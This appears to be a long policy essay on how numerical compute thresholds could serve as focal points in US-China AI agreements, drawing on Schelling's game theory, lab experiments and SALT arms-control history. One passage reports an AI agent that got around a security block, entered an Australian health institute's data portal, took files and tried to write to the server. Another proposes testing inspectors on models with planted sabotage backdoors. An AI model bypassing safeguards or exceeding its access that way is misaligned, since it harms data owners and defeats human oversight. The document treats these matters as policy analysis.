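# Numerical thresholds as focal points in international AI agreements

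## Limiting AI training between states that do not trust each other

States that distrust each other usually base their arms control and environmental treaties on things they can count. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to hold underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons. The parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987 agreed to cut their output of ozone-destroying chemicals by fixed percentages on fixed dates. A figure like 150 kilotons is a numerical threshold, a stated quantity at which a treaty duty begins. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the appeal of such figures with the idea of focal points, outcomes so conspicuous that each side expects the other to expect them.

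Researchers who fear that AI systems could escape human control have proposed a threshold of this sort for AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has drafted an agreement based on one. The threshold would cap the computation that anyone may use to train a model. The United States and China would have to be the main parties, since their companies build the most capable models. Each suspects the other of wanting to get ahead, which affects almost every aspect of how they could write the limit.

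### Agreements that no court can enforce

A treaty between great powers, unlike a private contract, has no court that can compel the parties to comply. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and enforcing its judgments falls to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both hold a veto. In 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had broken international law by backing armed rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a resolution that called on it to comply. When an arbitral tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea in 2016, China declared the award void and carried on as before.

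An agreement to limit AI training would therefore last only while each party can see that the other complies and prefers the deal to its collapse. These conditions are connected, and a rough sum shows how. Suppose that the deal is worth *v* a year to a state, compared with having no deal, and would run for *N* years. Secret cheating brings that state a further *g* a year, until the other side finds out after *T* years and the deal ends. A state that complies collects *vN*. A state that cheats collects (*v* + *g*)*T*. Compliance pays as long as

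*v*(*N* − *T*) > *gT*

If a deal is meant to last ten years and cheating takes one year to detect, cheating is worthwhile only when its yearly gain is more than nine times the yearly value of the deal. If detection takes five years, cheating is worthwhile whenever its yearly gain exceeds the deal's yearly value. Quick detection can therefore sustain a deal that neither side likes very much.

AI is a hard case for this calculation. A state that breaks a fishing quota loses most of the benefit once it stops, but a state that trains a prohibited model can keep benefiting from it long after discovery. Large training runs also take only weeks or months, so a delay in detection that hardly mattered for missile silos, which take years to build, could cover an entire run. The calculation also omits false alarms. If a state has complied but cannot prove it, the other side may leave an agreement that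 was working. The parties therefore need to choose a limit that a compliant state can show it has met.

No neutral police force exists, so states do much of the checking themselves. They use their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which arms control negotiators call national technical means, and sometimes agree to let inspectors in.

### What a limit on training would limit

A modern AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's output fits the examples in its training data. Each adjustment consists of additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. Engineers call these calculations floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the total number used to train a model is its training compute.

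Ordinary hardware can reach these totals. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would need about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, or a million billion billion operations. Other chips are faster or slower, so analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity.

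A limit on training compute gives a rival state something to look for, because chips take up space and draw electricity, and FLOP are simple to calculate from the number of chips and the days they run. Nobody can tell from outside a data center how dangerous the model inside it is. The treaty would still need counting rules, which set out what counts toward the limit and by how much. For example, the parties have to know whether the count restarts from zero when a company trains a finished model further.

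A pause is an agreed halt to AI training above a threshold. Developers could continue with smaller training runs, and people could keep using existing models. Unless the parties want the halt to be permanent, they also need a resumption test, which is the condition they must meet before paused training may restart.

### A measurement or a verdict

The two governments could build a set of small models and plant hidden faults in them, such as a tendency to sabotage computer code whenever a certain date appears in it. Inspectors would then search for the faults with the best tools safety researchers have. Under the treaty, training could restart once the inspectors found at least 99 of every 100 planted faults in two trials held six months apart. This would be a numeric test, which the parties meet when a stated measurement reaches a stated value. Each government could send its own technicians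 to count the faults found and would know the result before diplomats met.

Under an expert-panel test, the treaty could create a panel of fifteen scientists, with five from each of the two countries and five from elsewhere, and allow training to restart when ten of them judge it safe enough. This test also uses numbers, but they count votes, and a government that loses a vote cannot repeat it to check the result. It can only ask why the five outsiders voted as they did, and a suspicious government will suspect them of bias.

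The numeric test still has weaknesses. Inspectors could find 99 planted faults and miss the one that mattered, which the model had picked up by itself. A government in a hurry could also build tools that are good at finding planted faults and little else. A panel could notice both problems and refuse to approve. A numeric test also still needs experts to design the faults and decide what counts as finding one. The main difference is that they make most of their judgments while the rules are being drafted, before anybody knows which side will be ready to restart first, whereas a panel makes them at the end, when both governments know exactly who gains from approval.

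Under either test, the parties may disagree about whether the condition is met. The treaty therefore needs a default rule that determines whether the pause continues or lapses in that case.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other and, according to the US government, to keep humans in charge of major military action. They have not agreed to anything like a pause.

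*中美AI “拐点”？* ("A China-US AI 'Turning Point'?", 央视新闻, 2026), a program by the Chinese state broadcaster, recounts the history of the talks. The US and Chinese presidents agreed in San Francisco in 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. That November, in Lima, the presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a government dialogue again.

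Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists two AI agreements from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026: a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same two items, but the wording differed. As quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Americans wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" and the Chinese that it would occur "in November 2026", so a session in October would have satisfied only the American text. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese State Council's English text, published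 a day later, calls it AI. These differences did no harm in a promise to hold a meeting, but in a treaty that limits training, a mismatch of that size could be all the two sides need for a dispute.

The incident channel has larger gaps. Journalists compared it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but the leaders who used that line could send whatever they thought urgent. A warning system improves on such a hotline only if each side knows what it has to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what notice each side would give. Stan reported that American officials had proposed alerts before the summit for incidents that amount to national security threats, but the White House fact sheet does not define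 which incidents must be reported.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gathering Australian health data ran into a security block and got around it. According to 央视新闻, it entered the data portal of a government health institute, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australians on September 10. If an American agent did this to a Chinese ministry, it is unclear whether it would count as an incident, or whether the deadline for a warning would run from the break-in or from the company's discovery of it some two months later. A rule such as "within 72 hours of discovery" would be easy to write, but the September announcements do not contain one.

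Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told the same program that he understood the channel to be working already. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On October 8 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a short item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. On November 10 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent tied the dialogue to the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. According to the summary in The Straits Times'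 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models there. The exchange was still due a week later. After Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of an understanding between the two presidents about military AI, but the reports of these remarks mention neither a session of the dialogue nor an exchange of testing methods. The officials may have met quietly, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the exchange.

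That understanding is the newest of the three commitments. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, relies only on Bessent's account and includes no Chinese statement. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

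The wording comes close to a numerical limit, since it allows zero major operations without a human. Zero is clear, but "major" and "involved" are open to interpretation. CCTV News (央视新闻) retold a CNN report from September about an American patrol at sea, in which an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. Humans were involved throughout, but the military had begun preparing to board before an officer took a second look and found the error. It is also hard to see how China and the United States could check each other's compliance with such a promise, since satellites cannot show whether an officer read a report before approving it.

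### Figures for coal and none for computation

The AI items in the September package include only a date for a meeting, but other parts contain quantities. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), the two countries agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Customs officers in both countries can weigh the coal, but a counting rule would still help because the wording doesn't make clear whether the 10 million tons is for each year or for both together.

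The governments have set no figure because they have not yet tried to limit anything, so the absence of one does not show that AI is unsuited to numerical limits. Their dialogue involves no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan).

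The United States and China also showed distrust of each other in the same weeks. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. A limit on training compute would count these chips. On the same day, when a reporter asked about a supply-chain pact between the United States and nine other countries, Mao objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service). Bessent told CNBC that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead.

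In the sum above, Bessent's remark implies that *v* is small or negative for the United States, because a deal that lost it the lead would be worse than no deal. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, disagreed in comments to CCTV News. He argued that Washington and Moscow worked together to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country today wants AI to take over. If Hinton is right about the danger, both governments have a reason to value a limit, even if they dislike each other. For now, officials seem closer to Bessent's view. *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) describes a sweeping agreement to slow AI as unlikely and identifies an opening only for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

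If the two governments come to want a limit on AI training, their negotiators will have to work out what limit rivals can agree on and who has the authority to lift it.

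## Why a conspicuous number helps rivals agree

Two governments that both want a limit on AI training must still agree on a number. Suppose the United States and China would each prefer any cap between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP to no cap. Their common interest does not determine which number they should choose, and each has reasons to hold out for the one that suits it. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, studied this kind of bargaining, in which opponents also depend on each other. His explanation starts with people who have no conflicting interests and cannot communicate.

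### Agreeing without talking

A husband and wife lose each other in a department store without having arranged where to meet. Each has to guess where the other will go, knowing the other is making the same guess. They need a focal point, a place so obvious that each can be confident the other has thought of it too.

Thomas Schelling tried coordination puzzles on a few dozen people. When they had to meet a stranger in New York without having agreed on a place or time, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When two people would win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, 36 said heads and 6 said tails.

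A focal point has to be unique as well as prominent. Schelling gave some people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked where they would go to find a partner who had parachuted in somewhere else. Eleven chose the house and would have met, while four chose crossroads and each picked a different one. What stands out also depends on who is choosing, so negotiators from two countries need something that stands out in both. When Schelling asked people where they would meet someone in New York City, Grand Central was the most common answer, and he thought this might be because he ran the test in New Haven, Connecticut.

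Next he set the players' interests against each other. In one game, two players each write down how much of $100 they claim, without consulting each other. If the claims add up to $100 or less, each gets what they claimed. If the total is higher, both get nothing.

Suppose the first player expects the second to claim 100 − *x*. The first player then earns *x* by claiming *x*, less by claiming less, and nothing by claiming more, because the total would exceed 100. So *x* is the best reply to 100 − *x*, and by the same reasoning 100 − *x* is the best reply to *x*. This pair of claims is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own claim. An even split is a Nash equilibrium, and so are 70–30 and 99–1. In fact, all 101 ways to divide the full sum in whole dollars are equilibria. Self-interest gives the players a reason to divide the full sum, but it doesn't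 determine which division they should choose.

Even so, 36 of Schelling's 40 respondents claimed $50. Two others claimed $49 and $49.99, so a claim of $50 would have succeeded against at least 38 of the 40 and earned at least $47.50 on average. A claim of $60 would have succeeded against at most two and earned no more than $3 on average. The larger claim does badly only because everybody expects an even split. If everybody expected a 70–30 split, the player due to get $30 would get nothing by claiming $50.

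People can expect each other to settle on a principle as well as a number. In another game, two players with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a tax bill of $25, again without talking. Most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most players split the bill equally instead. Proportionality and equality are focal principles, conspicuous ideas of fairness from which people can derive a number. Whoever supplies the data can influence which principle comes to mind. Proportional cuts would look natural if AI talks opened with a table of each country's chips, whereas the same cap for everyone would look natural if they opened with the size of a single training run.

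### Where concessions stop

Schelling argued that negotiators, even though they can talk, face a problem similar to that of people who must guess where to meet without talking. In most negotiations, there is a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. At any deal in that range, at least one side would concede a little more rather than see the talks fail, and the other side probably knows it. The other side therefore has a reason to push for more, and the same reasoning applies to the next deal. Bargaining stops only at a point where each side expects the other to hold firm.

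A conspicuous number can give negotiators a place to stop conceding. A negotiator who has demanded 60 percent and falls back to 50 can hold firm there, because anyone who asks for more has to say where else the concessions would stop. A negotiator who falls back to 49 has no such defense, and the opponent will reasonably wonder whether they would also accept 48.

Schelling's best-known illustration is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use on each other in battle in the Second World War, although they never negotiated about it during the war. They could have followed many other rules, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side, or only after a warning. Any of these would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, and an army that broke the rule slightly could have claimed that it had understood it differently.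 "No gas" raises none of these questions, because any use of gas would clearly break the rule.

A rule that permits "some" tends to erode because each step is small and looks much like the one before. Schelling himself neglected this problem a year later. In a 1961 memo that reached President John F. Kennedy during the Berlin crisis, he proposed that if the United States had to use nuclear weapons, it use a few as a way of bargaining with Moscow. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) quotes a later objection from Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then answer with twelve. Neither side would have a reason to stop at three or six.

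This part of Schelling's theory fits a compute limit poorly. He concluded that tacit agreements need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP differs from one of 1.1 × 10^24 only in degree. Such a cap is like a rule that allows some poison gas in war. The equivalent of a rule that allows none would be a ban on all training, including the training of spam filters and weather models. Schelling later criticized arms control for being preoccupied with counting weapons.

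But in his account, the couple in the department store also have no problem if a sign tells lost customers to meet at the information booth. It doesn't matter who put the sign up or whether the booth is a sensible place, as long as each knows that the other can see it. A figure in a signed treaty can coordinate governments in the same way. Signing makes 10^24, until then one candidate among many, the only figure that both governments have publicly accepted. A run of 1.1 × 10^24 is then a breach of the treaty, however small the excess. The text has to be clear enough that both sides read the same figure in it.

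Before an agreement is signed, powers of ten help negotiators less than they seem to. Schelling asked 41 people to name an amount of money, which they would receive if they all named the same amount. All but three named a power of ten, but only twelve chose the most popular amount, $1 million. Favoring round numbers narrowed the options drastically but still left several. Negotiators choosing among 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would be in much the same position.

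Coordination can be harder when several options are prominent. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, paid students for choosing the same item as an unseen partner. When the items were two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 percent chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When the items were Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38 percent chose Shanghai, and the rest divided almost evenly between the presidents. Yet 92 percent named Shanghai when asked which item differed from the others, so students could see the clue but most did not use it to match their partner. A delegation that proposes four round numbers, with a good argument for each, may therefore make agreement harder.

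A third party can also supply a focal point. In another of Schelling's games, a person who had lost $16 and the person who had found it had to write down compatible claims or forfeit the money. A mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and all fifteen respondents followed the suggestion. This is a reason to let an expert panel decide when training may resume, since rivals may accept a verdict simply because it is the only one available. But the players had one mediator, who named one figure. If a panel split ten to five, with every scientist from one country among the five, the governments would have two verdicts to choose from.

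### When the number favors one side

Schelling called his own sample unscientific, and economists have since tested his idea with more people and real money. Their results support it less when one side gains more than the other.

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs of players choose between options labeled X and Y, and paid them only if they matched. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), reports that 76 percent chose X when each player would get $5 either way. At that rate, two randomly paired players would match 64 percent of the time. When one option instead gave $5.10 to the first player and $5 to the second, and the other did the reverse, the share choosing X fell to 52 percent. The matching rate fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from coin tosses, because players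 who stood to gain the extra ten cents from X chose it less often than their partners did. When the gap was $1 or $5, most players chose the option that paid them more, and pairs matched a little less than half the time.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, found that higher stakes improved coordination when both players earned the same, but made no difference when they earned different amounts. So even a great danger from AI may not push two governments toward a conspicuous cap that one of them dislikes. Any cap is likely to divide them this way, because a country whose engineers get more out of each FLOP will prefer a lower one, and both governments will know that.

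Players do better when the game looks more like bargaining. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, put two discs worth different amounts on a board with a home base for each player. Each player secretly claimed one or both discs. If both claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. In some games one disc lay near each player's base, which didn't change the rules but suggested that each player should take the nearer disc. In others the discs lay in neutral positions. The table shows players' expected earnings as a percentage of the money available, based on the figures in the review.

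| Value of the two discs | Discs near the bases | Discs in neutral positions |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict of interest | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Position still helped when the discs were worth 6 and 5, a much wider gap than the ten cents that ruined coordination in the X and Y game. One likely reason is that people know the rule "take the disc near you" from ordinary life, while the letter X has no connection with who should get what. When the discs were worth 10 and 1, position helped very little. This suggests that negotiators setting a compute limit should first reduce what either side stands to gain from the exact figure, perhaps through concessions elsewhere in the deal, and only then rely on a round number to close the remaining gap.

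Laboratory evidence counts against the idea that governments will agree more easily while neither knows whom the limit will favor. Isoni and colleagues report that players in a later version of the disc game, who did not know all the values, followed the closeness clue less often than players in comparable games with full information.

Fairness can also provide a focal point. Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* argues that shared ideas of justice can guide even selfish people, because they pick out one equilibrium among many. But there is often more than one fair answer. In experiments that Alvin Roth and his colleagues ran around 1980, two players bargained over 100 points, and each point gave its owner a 1 percent chance of winning a personal prize. Players who knew only their own prizes tended to split the points 50–50. Players who knew both prizes often equalized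 their expected winnings instead. With prizes of $20 and $5, for example, the player with the $20 prize would get 20 points and the other player would get 80.

People also consider who owns what when they decide how to divide something. Judith Mehta and her colleagues let two players divide £10 that they could earn only by combining four aces. When one player held three aces and the other held one, about half of each group claimed £5. A third of those with one ace claimed £2.50, in proportion to their cards. Only 12 percent of those with three aces claimed the matching £7.50, while 24 percent asked for £6. The United States and China could disagree in the same way about chips, with one calling for an equal cap and the other for cuts in proportion to what each country owns. Both would be appealing to principles that people already use.

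### The objection that diplomats can talk

Most of these players could not communicate, while diplomats can spend years negotiating a single clause. Two people with telephones can agree to meet anywhere in New York, so they do not need a focal point like Grand Central. If people needed focal points only when they could not communicate, Schelling's theory would have little relevance to treaties.

Schelling replied that if negotiators have a deadline, there is a last moment at which each side must decide whether to hold out or give way without further discussion. They are then back in the silent game. Because both sides can see this coming, the outcome that would stand out at the end also affects what they say earlier. Even while they are talking, a delegation can call any position final, and its opponents must still work out whether it means it.

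Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui tested this reply in 2014 by giving players of the disc game 90 seconds to make and withdraw claims while watching each other's moves on screen. Many pairs both claimed the most valuable disc and waited for the other to give in just before time ran out, much as one would expect from Schelling's argument. In one game with an uneven layout, the player whose base lay near the more valuable discs earned 10 percent more on average over 72 matches, according to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017). But Isoni and colleagues conclude from the full set of games that such clues have only a second-order effect when people can bargain openly. Players first made sure they left no money unclaimed, then tried to divide it as equally as possible. Position mattered mainly when several divisions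 met both aims equally well, and it then influenced who got the larger share.

So the objection is partly right. A government that considers a limit lopsided will not accept it just because the number is round. People reject deals they consider unfair even when refusing loses them money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders often reject offers below 20 percent. Roundness is more likely to help at the end of a negotiation, when the two sides have agreed on what is fair and are choosing among figures that both would accept.

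The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 fits this description. Its drafters had to decide how many of the executive council's 51 members must approve an on-site inspection. The United States insisted on a simple majority, or 26, because it wanted inspections to be easy to start. China wanted them to be hard to start, so it insisted on two-thirds, or 34. Both had picked conspicuous fractions that suited them. China eventually moved to three-fifths, or 31. After years of talks, the delegations split the difference, and the final text requires at least 30. That is a round number exactly halfway between 26 and 34, though no principle of inspection singles it out.

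Schelling collected older examples of negotiators settling on a conspicuous number. After long discussion of complicated formulas, the countries that financed the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s agreed to give 1 percent of gross national product each. Oil-producing states in the Middle East adopted 50–50 royalty deals in quick succession soon after the Second World War. Robert Sugden, one of the economists behind the disc experiments, suggested to the American Economic Association that something similar happened in the Cold War. The United States stayed out of Hungary in 1956 and the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962, as if each had accepted that the other would prevail near its own base.

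These cases show that governments do settle on conspicuous outcomes when the stakes are high, but they are much weaker evidence that conspicuousness was the cause. The 1 percent formula was also the preference of the United States, the most powerful country in the negotiations. The United States had the stronger forces around Cuba, and the Soviet Union had them around Hungary, so military strength alone could account for both retreats. People also remember negotiations that ended on a round number better than those that ended on a number like 37.4. Mikhail Troitskiy, a scholar of international relations, has looked for focal points in the numbers in arms control treaties.

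The objection also doesn't account for what happens after signing. Diplomats can discuss a clause for as long as they like, but a government that finds an unexplained data center in satellite pictures has to judge what its rival is doing, and it can't rely much on the rival's assurances. Each side then needs to know what the other will regard as a breach, and a clear figure helps with this even if it played no part in reaching the deal.

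### A danger point that nobody knows

Schelling's players knew what they would lose if they failed to agree. Negotiating a compute limit is harder because nobody knows how much training compute it takes to produce a model that escapes control. Climate negotiators are similarly unsure how much warming would set off a catastrophe, and economists have studied the effects of this kind of uncertainty in the laboratory.

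Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared groups that knew where a dangerous threshold lay with groups that did not. They divided 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

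If the other nine members buy 15 chips each, the tenth member's fifteenth chip brings the total to the threshold of 150. That chip costs €1 and is worth €15.05 to its buyer, so it is clearly worth buying. In other groups, the experimenters drew the threshold at random from between 100 and 200 after everyone had bought. Within that range, one more chip improves the group's chance of escape by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. Adding the usual €0.05, the buyer gets back only €0.20 of the €1 spent, while the ten members together get back €2. Each member therefore does better by not buying, even though all of them would be better off if everyone bought.

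The students behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Barrett and Dannenberg found that 18 of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. More than half of the students bought exactly 15 chips, the equal share of 150 and the obvious focal point. Among the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80 percent chance of it. Students in these groups bought about half as many chips on average as those who knew the threshold, even though they had proposed higher targets. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not stop groups from avoiding it. All ten groups that knew the threshold, but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, avoided it.

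The two governments therefore don't have to agree on how bad an AI disaster would be. Disagreement about where the danger begins is the greater obstacle, and even a little is enough to prevent a deal. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds its price of €1 only if *w* is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a similar cutoff in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that four groups in ten avoided the loss when the threshold lay between 145 and 155, and none did when it lay between 140 and 160.

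Real governments get more than one chance to act, so Hurlstone and colleagues ran a similar game over ten rounds. Groups had a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss when they knew the threshold and a 42 percent chance when it could lie anywhere between $0 and $240. When a warning halfway through the game narrowed that range to $108 to $132, the chance was 61 percent, although the improvement could have been luck. A vaguer warning did not help.

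Nobody can place the danger point for AI training that precisely, and it probably moves as developers learn to do more with less compute. Fear of crossing it is therefore unlikely to sustain a limit by itself. The parties can know the treaty's own figure exactly, because they choose it. But the known threshold worked in the laboratory because any group that fell short automatically suffered a heavy loss. No such loss automatically follows when a training run passes 10^24 FLOP, so the other government has to impose one, for example by resuming its own training or cutting off the supply of chips.

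Climate policy shows that governments can agree on a conspicuous number without committing to the emission cuts needed to meet it. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, they recognized the round figure of 2 degrees Celsius as the limit of acceptable warming, but each country chose its own cuts. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the pledges all but guaranteed that warming would exceed the limit. They contrast the accord with the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so that a government lost more than it saved by not joining.

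A cap on individual training runs makes it easier to assign responsibility than the 2-degree goal does. Warming depends on every country's emissions, so each country can blame the others for the total. A training run above the cap is the work of a particular developer, and that developer's government has to answer for it.

Groups are also more likely to meet an uncertain threshold when it costs them less. Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports their most recent experiment, in which 750 people played online in groups of five. It compared a threshold that took half of the players' money with one that took three-quarters. At the cheaper threshold, uncertainty did not significantly reduce contributions, and 80 percent of the groups that faced it still reached the expected value. At the more expensive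 one, 64 percent of groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, but only 28 percent did when they did not know it. A cap that leaves most commercial AI work alone would therefore be more likely to succeed than one that requires both countries to give up most of what they are building, even if the stricter cap were closer to the true danger point.

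## Choosing what to count

Before two governments can bargain over a figure, they have to decide what it will measure. A limit on AI could count training compute, chips or points on a test, just as a limit on nuclear forces could count missiles or warheads. States that distrust each other need a unit that each can observe without taking the other's word for it, and that inspectors can measure before any harm occurs. The count must also rise and fall with the danger that worries the parties, and it must be hard for a government to keep the count low while continuing the activity the limit is meant to restrain.

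Two of these properties affect the opening calculation about cheating. A visible unit shortens *T*, the time before the other side finds out, and a unit that is hard to evade lowers *g*, the yearly gain from cheating. The calculation has no term for how closely the unit tracks the danger, and a famous nuclear limit failed in that respect.

### Holes in the ground

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, with two agreements. One restricted missile defenses, and the other, the five-year Interim Agreement, limited offensive forces by counting launchers. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a senator on the Intelligence Committee, explained in *The SALT Process* (1979) that a launcher for a land-based missile is "a hole in the ground" and that the warheads do the killing.

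Silos were practical to count because they cannot move and satellites could photograph them. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, said in 1972 that such satellites were the primary means of verifying SALT, according to The Space Review. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists 1,054 silos and 656 submarine launch tubes for the United States at signing, and 1,618 silos and 740 tubes for the Soviet Union. Each side could add some tubes if it scrapped older launchers.

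The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries were learning to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target, using what were called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). The Soviet Union had more launchers, 2,358 to 1,710. But the United States had more warheads, about 5,900 to 3,700, according to a 1972 letter from the White House aide Alexander Haig that Kieninger (2016) cites from the archives in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*.

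The American lead depended on the Soviet Union not deploying MIRVs, but it began deploying them in 1974. A senior Pentagon official told the Senate that by 1979 each side had added about 3,000 warheads since the agreement. Soviet engineers had also fitted a much larger missile, the SS-19, into slightly enlarged versions of existing silos. Each SS-19 carried six warheads, but its silo still counted as one launcher. General Edward Rowny, who was on the American team that negotiated the next treaty, SALT II, recalled in *Representative, Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)*, part of his memoirs, that the Soviet Union ended up with about 6,000 warheads on land-based missiles to America's 2,000.

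The launcher limit itself held. Reading SALT I strictly, Moynihan found no conclusive proof of a major Soviet violation. The Soviets mostly kept to the terms they had signed, but ignored the hopes the Americans had stated.

Negotiators knew about MIRVs at the time. Kieninger recounts that American intelligence could detect MIRV flight tests but could not tell a deployed missile with several warheads from one with a single warhead. Checking would have required inspectors, whom Moscow refused to admit. The two governments therefore could have stopped MIRVs only before either had tested them enough to deploy them. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, pressed for a halt in 1969. He warned that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

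President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted MIRVs, so they attached a demand for on-site inspection to their proposed ban, expecting Moscow to reject it. The Americans had been testing for well over a year and still needed to produce the weapons, so their proposal covered testing and deployment but not production. The Soviets were behind and still needed to test, so their reply covered production and deployment but left out testing.

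Governments choose a unit partly for how easily they can check it, but they also prefer units that leave their own strengths unrestricted. The Soviet Union wanted SALT to count American nuclear forces based near Soviet borders, while the United States wanted to deal with them outside SALT, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) (SALT II)*. In the 1980s, negotiators were still deciding whether to count launchers, warheads or throw-weight (the load a missile can carry).

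SALT II partly fixed the count. Nobody could see how many warheads sat on a missile in its silo, so the negotiators agreed to count each missile as carrying the largest number with which its type had been tested (Congressional Research Service, 1982). That tied the count to flight tests, which both sides could observe.

### A ban with no quantity in it

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature about six weeks before the signing of SALT I. Its first article bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, but it sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum number of grams of anthrax.

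The drafters had good reasons to leave out a figure. Germs multiply, so a laboratory can turn a small vial into a large stock within days, and a limit in grams would restrain hardly anyone. Vaccine makers also need some of the same microbes as weapon makers. The two differ in what they intend to do with the microbes, but satellite images can't reveal intent, and the convention provides for no routine inspections.

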